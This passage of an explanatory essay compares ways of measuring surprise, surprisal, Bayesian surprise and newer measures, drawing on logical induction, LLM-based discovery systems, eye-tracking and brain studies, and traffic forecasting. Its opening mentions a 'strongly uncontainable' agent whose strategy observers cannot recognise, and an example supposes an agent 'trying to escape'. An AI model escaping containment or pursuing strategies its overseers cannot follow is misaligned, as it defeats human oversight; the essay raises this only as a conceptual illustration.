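He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it uses facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognize its strategy as a good one if we saw it in advance. Someone from the 11th century could understand cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but would see no reason to expect an air conditioner to work if shown a sketch of one. This creates a different problem for Bayesian surprise. If the agent builds the machine, the observer can see and describe what it did, but "it is cooling the house" and "it is building a useless box" may seem to fit equally well, so her beliefs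 about the agent barely change until the room gets cold. Faraji and colleagues distinguish the surprise of being puzzled from the surprise of being enlightened, and cite the saying that people laugh twice at a joke, once when they hear it and once when they get it. Here the two kinds of surprise might come days apart, and an observer who never learns why the house is cool may never feel the second.

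Theories of growing awareness describe how a predictor should revise her credences when she discovers a possibility that wasn't on her list. In one such theory, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call reverse Bayesianism, the old possibilities lose probability to the new one but keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the predictor had credences of 0.5 in "mostly left" and 0.5 in "mostly right", and on seeing the agent climb she thinks of a new hypothesis, "it is trying to escape". If she gives that a credence of 0.8, the other two fall to 0.1 each. The theory fixes the ratio between the old hypotheses but not the credence she should give the new one. In later work, Karni and Vierø also let people expect such discoveries without knowing what they will be, which is close to keeping a catch-all.

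Measuring her surprise at this change reverses the earlier conclusion about which distribution should come first in the KL divergence. With the posterior first, the divergence is infinite because the new hypothesis has a posterior of 0.8 and a prior of zero. With the prior first, the new hypothesis contributes nothing and the divergence is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The posterior must come first to keep the divergence finite when a hypothesis disappears, but the prior must come first when one appears. If she drops one hypothesis and adds another on the same day, the divergence is infinite in either order.

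### Moves that follow from what the predictor knows

Itti and Baldi say that surprise can come from limited computing resources, but the theory of probability they build on cannot represent this kind of surprise.

Suppose an agent goes left or right according to the binary digits of π, starting from the trillionth. The predictor knows this and the definition of π, so the agent's first move follows logically from what she knows. The rules of probability therefore require her to give that move a credence of 1. If she gives it 0.5 because she can't work out the digit in time, she breaks the rules, although nobody would call her unreasonable.

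If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, an ideal reasoner with a copy of the program would assign that move zero surprisal and zero Bayesian surprise. A weak player who had a copy but no time to run it would be as surprised as someone without one. She is surprised because she hasn't done the calculation, whereas ordinary Bayesian theory assumes that all calculations are already done. If she works out the next move overnight, her credence in it could rise from 0.5 to 1 without any new observation, and Bayes' rule does not cover changes of that kind.

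Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating the result of the unfinished calculation as an unknown fact. The predictor who thinks a queen sacrifice has a 2% chance of winning does this, and her 2% can be a sensible summary of how often similar-looking sacrifices win. Surprisal then works as usual, and so does Bayesian surprise about whether the sacrifice wins. This is enough for most purposes, but it fails if she combines contradictory beliefs, like the earlier ones about Kasparov and his random substitute.

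Logical induction, introduced in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to justify such probabilities more rigorously. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes. They treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays out if the claim is true. A traditional Dutch book argument requires that nobody, even someone who has already finished every calculation, can be sure of making money from the predictor. Logical induction has a weaker requirement, that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount.

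This requirement makes the algorithm's probabilities converge and become consistent with each other in the long run. If no fast method can find a pattern in the digits of π, the algorithm's probability that a distant binary digit is 1 approaches one half until it has had time to compute the digit. This makes sense of the forecast that the rules of probability forbade. A predictor of this kind that can't yet calculate the agent's move can give each direction a probability of about 0.5, so the move has a surprisal of about 1 bit.

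The algorithm doesn't yet give a usable measure of surprise. Its guarantees concern the long run and barely constrain the probability of a particular move on a particular day. It is also far too slow to run on anything interesting. Bayesian surprise is harder still to measure because this predictor's beliefs change with every day of computing, even when the agent does nothing. To find how much a move surprised her, we would have to compare her beliefs after seeing it with the beliefs she would have reached on the same day without seeing it.

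### Asking a language model what it believes

A researcher who accepts the theory still has to find out what a predictor believes. Language models are convenient subjects, because a researcher can ask one the same question many times, with and without a piece of evidence, and it won't remember the earlier answers. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses this repeated questioning to search datasets for surprising findings. Its hypotheses are about the data, such as how two variables are related, but the same procedure could measure a model's beliefs about an agent's habits.

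The system works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a hypothesis about the dataset.
2. The researchers' program asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the "true" answers.
3. Other copies of the model write and run code to test the hypothesis.
4. The program shows the model the results and asks n more times.

The system starts with a uniform distribution over the chance that the hypothesis holds up. It treats the k "true" answers from step 2 as k successes in n trials, and the updated distribution is the prior. It then adds the answers from step 4 as n further trials to get the posterior. The system calculates Bayesian surprise as KL(posterior ‖ prior), but it counts a finding as surprising only if the mean belief also crosses 50%. The search uses only this yes-or-no result, not the number of bits.

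Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. The Bayesian surprise is 3.5 bits. The average belief falls only from 0.75 to 0.45, because the formula pools the answers from before and after. If all ten answers switch from "true" to "false", the measured belief ends at exactly 0.5. If the model answers "true" eight times both before and after, the formula still gives 0.12 bits, because 20 answers produce a more confident belief than ten. Requiring the belief to cross 50% removes this last error, but the pooled posterior still poorly represents the model's belief after seeing the evidence.

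Agarwal and colleagues ran the system with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It decided where to look next using Monte Carlo tree search, which balances returning to productive areas with trying new ones. This method found 5% to 29% more results that counted as surprising than other search methods did, and it did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

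People with graduate training in science and engineering also rated the findings. They found 67% of the results surprising when the search aimed for Bayesian surprise, but only 11% when it aimed for findings that the model labeled surprising. So comparing the model's answers before and after the evidence worked much better than prompting it to label findings as surprising.

AutoDiscovery asks for the model's prior on each hypothesis without telling it what the search has already found. After finding that richer districts have better schools, it can count a slight variation on that result as another surprise. In the follow-up *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave the model the earlier findings before asking for its prior. They used GPT-5-mini on five datasets, with 200 hypotheses per run, and counted a finding as surprising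 if the average belief moved by at least 0.3. The average number of surprising findings per run fell from 85 to 53.

The size of the drop depended on which earlier findings the model was shown. Showing it the 25 most similar ones removed about 32 surprises per run, and showing it all of them removed 28. Both also created some new surprises. The new prior took earlier findings into account, but the posterior was still based only on the latest test, so the two don't quite represent the same observer's beliefs.

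Experts in neuroscience and social science confirmed that some of the original surprises were repeats. They each compared 50 hypotheses with the five most similar earlier findings. They judged that earlier findings already largely implied 30% of the neuroscience hypotheses that had been surprising to the model, and 25% of those in social science.

When Agarwal and colleagues changed only the reward to the corrected measure, the search found almost the same number of real surprises as before. The number rose by 31% on average when they also changed how the system chose its hypotheses, so that it skipped those where the reminders had already shifted the model's belief and favored those least like anything it had tested.

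## Which measure matches how people react?

When AutoDiscovery searched for findings that changed a model's beliefs, people found two thirds of the results surprising. Bayesian surprise therefore captures some of what people mean by "surprising", but this result doesn't show that it does so better than surprisal. To choose between the two measures, we need to know how people react to improbable events that don't change their beliefs. Most of the evidence comes from reactions to video clips, dots and sounds, and much less from reactions to agents' actions.

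### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people as they watched clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television. The 50 clips lasted just over 25 minutes in total, and four people watched each one. The recordings contained 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another.

A computer model gave each screen location a surprise score that changed from moment to moment. It passed small patches of the image through 72 detectors for simple features such as color, orientation and motion. It then calculated how far each new frame shifted a probability distribution over simple statistical descriptions of the patch.

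Each time a viewer's eyes began to jump, Itti and Baldi looked up the score of the place where the eyes would land and the score of a place chosen at random, repeating the random choice 100 times. They used KL divergence again to compare the scores of the real targets with those of the random ones. A result of zero would mean that people looked at surprising places no more often than they would by chance, and a higher result would mean that they favored those places more strongly.

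Itti and Baldi tested five other measures in the same way. Three described the still image: how much the brightness varied within a patch, how many edges it had, and its entropy. The other two were motion and saliency, which picks out features that differ from their surroundings. Surprise did nearly 20% better than saliency, the best of the five, and 60% better than entropy, the best of the still-image measures. A map of where the other three viewers were looking predicted better than all six measures, and Itti and Baldi treated it as an upper limit.

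About 72% of saccades went to places that were more surprising than average. The share rose to 76% for targets that at least two viewers chose, 80% for at least three and 84% for all four. The share for random targets is probably below 50%, because a few very high scores pull the average above the typical score.

This is good evidence that belief change, in the model's sense, helps to predict where people look. It is much weaker evidence against surprisal, which was not among the measures tested. The entropy measure describes how varied a patch is, not how improbable the viewer thought it was. Saliency is closer to surprisal because it detects outliers, but it doesn't use the same beliefs as the surprise model. A fair test would calculate surprisal and Bayesian surprise from the same probabilities and compare how well each predicts the saccades.

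The scoring method also ignores the scale of the measure. Squaring every surprise score would have left the result unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that a place with twice as many bits of surprise is twice as attractive.

For our purposes, the model's largest limitation is that it has no beliefs about agents. If a man in a crowd opened an umbrella under a clear sky, the model would register a change of color and some motion, but not that he was doing something odd.

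### Separating improbability from belief change

Improbable events usually change beliefs too, so most reactions fit both measures. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable if one is always a rising function of the other, because both then explain any reaction equally well. They point out that most experiments have included only one measure. Researchers who included several mostly compared how well each fitted the data, and few looked for cases where the measures make opposite predictions.

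The task in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* (2016) creates such cases. On each trial, participants saw a shape and heard a tone, then won or lost money. Each cue could signal a win or a loss, but only one of the two was relevant at any point, and it correctly predicted the outcome 90% of the time. Participants had to work out which one.

Ignoring the chance that the rule has just switched, suppose someone is 90% sure that the shape matters. If the shape points to a win and the tone to a loss, losing has a surprisal of 2.47 bits. It also lowers her credence that the shape matters to 50%, for a Bayesian surprise of 0.74 bits. If both cues point to a win, losing is less probable, with a surprisal of 3.32 bits. But it is equally improbable whichever cue matters, so it doesn't change her credence and its Bayesian surprise is zero.

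O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update in parietal and anterior cingulate*, separated the two measures with colored dots. Seventeen people had to look as quickly as possible at a dot that appeared on a circle. The dots stayed in roughly the same area for 10 to 20 trials, then moved to a new area, and a change of color marked the start of each new run. On a quarter of trials, a gray dot appeared at a random place. Participants knew that gray dots did not help predict where later dots would appear.

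A gray dot could be as unexpected as the first dot of a new run, but only the first dot of a run gave participants a reason to change their forecast. They took longer than usual to move their eyes to both kinds of dot, with no significant difference between the two. They then looked longer than usual at dots that started a new run, but not at gray ones. On the trial after a gray dot, they took 408 milliseconds, close to the usual 402, so they had apparently not used the gray dot to predict later ones.

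O'Reilly and colleagues also estimated surprisal and updating for every trial. Both affected all the eye-movement times somewhat, so these times don't separate the two cleanly. Pupil size did separate them, because pupils widened with surprisal, from about half a second after the dot appeared, and slightly later narrowed with updating. A second experiment with 18 people, which removed the eye movements and the color differences, gave the same pattern. In brain scans, surprisal went with activity in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps direct the eyes, while updating went with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

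Their measure of updating compares forecasts of where the next dot will appear, so it is closer to postdictive surprise than to Bayesian surprise.

Kolossa, Kopp and Fingscheidt (2015), in *A Computational Analysis of the Bayesian Brain*, measured credences in hypotheses. Participants watched four balls being drawn from a hidden urn and then judged which of two types the urn was. The odds between the types were 9 to 1 in some conditions and 7 to 3 in others. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each ball.

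Three parts of that response each varied with a different quantity. A wave called the P3a, strongest over the middle of the scalp about 356 milliseconds after the ball appeared, varied with the change in beliefs about the urn. The P3b, which was strongest further back at about 380 milliseconds, varied with the surprisal of the ball. A slow wave at about 504 milliseconds varied with the change in the forecast for the next ball. The fit improved when Kolossa and colleagues assumed that people distort probabilities, and improved again when they let the distortion differ from person to person. On average, people acted as if they were less certain than Bayes' rule would make them.

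Other experiments have found a less clear division between surprise and updating, and the details seem to depend on the task. According to *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (2019), part of the anterior cingulate cortex reflected updating in two studies but surprise in a third, which found no region that responded to updating alone. In *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* (2026), a single measure of surprise correlated with brain activity in the time windows of both the P3a and the P3b.

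The broader finding has stronger support. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* (2020) reports a response to improbable events that remains after controlling for how much people learned from them. Timing also offers some support. In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning* (2021), a study of touch, signs of Bayesian surprise appeared 140 to 180 milliseconds after a stimulus, later than the first signs of confidence-corrected surprise. That order makes sense, since only Bayesian surprise requires computing the person's posterior first.

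People appear to react both to improbability and to changes in belief, and the reactions differ. We can't determine from brain recordings which of the two should be called "surprise". O'Reilly and colleagues use the word only for surprisal and call the change in beliefs "updating". *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* (2019) follows Itti and Baldi's usage but acknowledges that researchers disagree about the term.

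### What people call surprising

Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso took a more direct approach and tested several formulas against people's own reports of surprise. Their own formula compares an event with its most probable alternative. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) reports that participants saw a set of probabilities and an outcome, and rated their surprise. The most expected outcome didn't surprise them, even when it was far from certain. This counts against raw surprisal, which is above zero for any outcome that isn't certain.

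This evidence may count even more against Bayesian surprise. If participants accepted the probabilities they were shown, they could learn nothing about those probabilities from the outcomes, so Bayesian surprise was zero every time. Yet some outcomes did surprise them. A defender could reply that participants doubted the stated probabilities, or that learning the outcome was itself a change in belief. But the second reply makes Bayesian surprise the same as surprisal, because the KL divergence from learning for certain that an outcome has occurred equals that outcome's surprisal.

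The sound-sequence study described earlier also supports surprisal, since average surprisal matched people's ratings of unpredictability better than Bayesian surprise did. But unpredictability is a property of a whole sequence, and people might call a sequence unpredictable without being surprised by any one sound.

*Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Goh and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that favors measuring surprise by belief change. A black cat on a white bench is an unlikely sight, but few people would find it surprising. Almost any scene is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, so surprisal needs a rule about how much detail to include. Bayesian surprise doesn't need such a rule, because seeing the color of the bench doesn't change people's beliefs about cats.

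In one study, 106 people recruited online marked 15 facts about topics in science and history as surprising or not and noted which they already knew. They then ranked five of the facts and compared their ranking with those of two algorithms. One algorithm measured how much a Wikipedia article differed from others in the same category, and the other counted how often words appeared together on web pages.

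Of the 85 people who judged the algorithms, 81% thought at least one ranking was close to their own view. Neither algorithm was a clear favorite. The correlation between the first algorithm's scores and people's average ratings was only 0.27, rising to 0.33 after adjusting for how familiar the category was.

Neither algorithm calculates Bayesian surprise or a particular reader's surprisal, so the study can't show which measure better matches people's reactions. Its clearest result is that people were much less likely to be surprised by facts they already knew. Both measures predict this, since a known fact is neither improbable nor informative. Chhibber and colleagues also found some agreement among people with different knowledge. For example, 10 of the 13 who ranked facts about human-animal hybrids put "furry fandom" first.

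### Surprising drivers

Drivers constantly predict what other people will do, so traffic is a natural place to study surprise at agents' actions. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo used recordings of other vehicles near the company's cars. They used a neural network trained on real traffic to predict a probability distribution over each vehicle's positions during the next few seconds.

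To measure belief change, they compared two forecasts of the same moment, one made now and one made two seconds earlier. They call the KL divergence between them "Bayesian surprise", although it too is closer to postdictive surprise.

This quantity is rarely zero in practice. The newer forecast uses more information, so it is usually more precise even if the vehicle does exactly what the older one predicted. Suppose both forecasts are bell curves with the same center, but the standard deviation is 2 meters in the older one and half a meter in the newer one. The KL divergence is then 1.32 bits, although nothing unexpected has happened.

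A car with its turn signal on raises a related problem. Its driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch the signal off. Another driver who considers both likely will learn something when she finds out which is true, but neither answer should surprise her.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose a measure called Antithesis. It adds up the same terms as KL divergence, but includes only outcomes that meet two conditions. The outcome must have become more probable, and its surprisal under the old forecast must have been higher than that forecast's entropy, so that it was less expected than average. The following examples use a simple forecast of whether a car will change lanes:

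| What happens | Probability of a lane change | KL divergence (bits) | Antithesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car with no signal stays in its lane | 0.05 to 0.001 | 0.07 | 0 |
| A car with its signal on starts to move over | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 |
| A car with no signal starts to swerve | 0.05 to 0.8 | 2.75 | 3.20 |

Antithesis is higher than KL divergence in the last row because it leaves out the negative term for staying in the lane.

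They also propose a replacement for surprisal, called Residual Information:

Residual Information of a = log₂ (P_max / P(a))

P_max is again the probability of the most likely outcome. If a car will go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, going left scores 0 and going right scores 1.22 bits. This fits the finding that the most expected outcome doesn't surprise people.

Residual Information also works better for positions on a road. To calculate surprisal there, we have to divide the road into sections, and halving the length of each section adds about 1 bit to every score. With the formula from Macedo and colleagues, scores shrink toward zero as the sections get shorter. Residual Information depends on the ratio of two probabilities that shrink together, so it settles at a fixed value. For a bell-curve forecast, a car two standard deviations from the center scores 2.89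 bits however finely we divide the road.

Like the formula from Macedo and colleagues, both new measures have the drawback that a predictor who thinks every outcome is equally likely never scores above zero.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues tried all four measures on a car suddenly cutting in front of another and on a car braking abruptly during a right turn. Surprisal stayed above zero during ordinary driving, especially in the braking example, and Antithesis was zero more often than KL divergence was. Measures of belief change can also respond earlier, because hard braking changes the forecast of a car's position before it changes the position itself much.

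The researchers chose these events because the maneuvers looked surprising, and they didn't measure anyone's reactions. The examples show that the new measures stay low when researchers think they should, but not that the measures match what drivers feel.

Response times could provide such a test, but they are hard to measure on real roads because it's often unclear when to start the clock. A driver approaching a red light may slow down before the car ahead does, so she has no single event to respond to. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues describe a 2022 proposal by Johan Engström and others to start the clock when the first surprising evidence appears. On this account, the driver responds once enough evidence has built up to convince her that she needs to act, so belief change explains when people brake in response to another agent.

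### Darwin's choice of books

KL divergence can also describe a person's own choices. Murdock (2019), in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*, studied the books that Charles Darwin recorded reading between 1837 and 1860. A statistical model learned 80 topics from words that tend to occur together, and represented each book as a mixture of them. Murdock then calculated the KL divergence of each book's mixture from that of the previous book, and from that of all the books recorded before it.

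Darwin's reading was less surprising, in this sense, than random orderings of the same books constrained by publication date. From 1846, when he was turning to the study of barnacles, his books departed more from his past reading as a whole. From 1856, as he gathered his notes on species, each book also tended to differ more from the one before. The statistical evidence was stronger for the first shift than for the second.

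Murdock links the measure to belief revision and uses the term "cognitive surprise". The measure compares the topics a book contains with the topics a reader would expect if the book resembled his earlier reading, so it is a kind of prediction gap. It isn't Bayesian surprise in the strict sense, because it has no hypotheses and no posterior.

The two divergences can differ greatly in size. Suppose Darwin had read nine books that were half geology and half zoology on average, and the tenth was 90% geology. The divergence of the new book from his past reading is 0.531 bits, calculated as for the first "left" in the left-right example. But if all ten books count equally, his average only moves from 50% to 54% geology, and the divergence of the new average from the old one is less than 0.005 bits.

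The measure also describes how the books might have surprised Darwin, not how much his choices would have surprised someone trying to predict them. An observer who expected him to keep reading about the same topics could use the same numbers, but a friend who knew about the barnacles would have made different predictions. We can't tell from the notebooks whether either of them, or Darwin himself, was surprised.

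### Reactions to an agent's actions

Of this evidence, only the traffic work scores agents' actions as they happen, and its two examples include no human reactions. In the mazes discussed earlier, computer models predicted what people would do, so those results don't show how a human observer reacts either. The brain studies give a reason to expect two kinds of reaction to an agent, one to the improbable action and one to what it reveals. But those studies used dots and urns, which have no goals, so their findings may not apply to agents.

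The left-right agent suggests how to test this. In the table below, Antithesis compares forecasts of the agent's next move before and after the action, and all values are in bits:

| Action | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise | Residual Information | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known coin-tosser goes left | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar agent goes left on its first move | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
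| The same agent then goes right | 2.47 | 0.74 | 2.19 | 0.74 |
| An agent stands still, as it does once in a thousand turns | 9.97 | 0 | 8.96 | 0 |

Researchers could show people these four cases, ask how surprised they were, and measure their pupil size and how long they looked. If people rate standing still as the most surprising, improbability matters more to them than belief change. If they are also surprised by the unfamiliar agent's first move, but not by the coin-tosser's, Bayesian surprise accounts for a reaction that the two newer measures do not.

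The hard part would be making sure participants held the intended beliefs. O'Reilly and colleagues could tell people that gray dots meant nothing, but someone who sees an agent stop may start to wonder why. If she suspects the agent is tired, lost or waiting for someone, the action has changed her beliefs, so its Bayesian surprise is no longer zero. Researchers would need to ask participants for their explanations as well as their ratings.

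None of these experiments varied the agent's ability, so they don't test whether people are more surprised by more intelligent agents. The chess experiment proposed earlier could test this if it also had human spectators report how surprised they were after each move.
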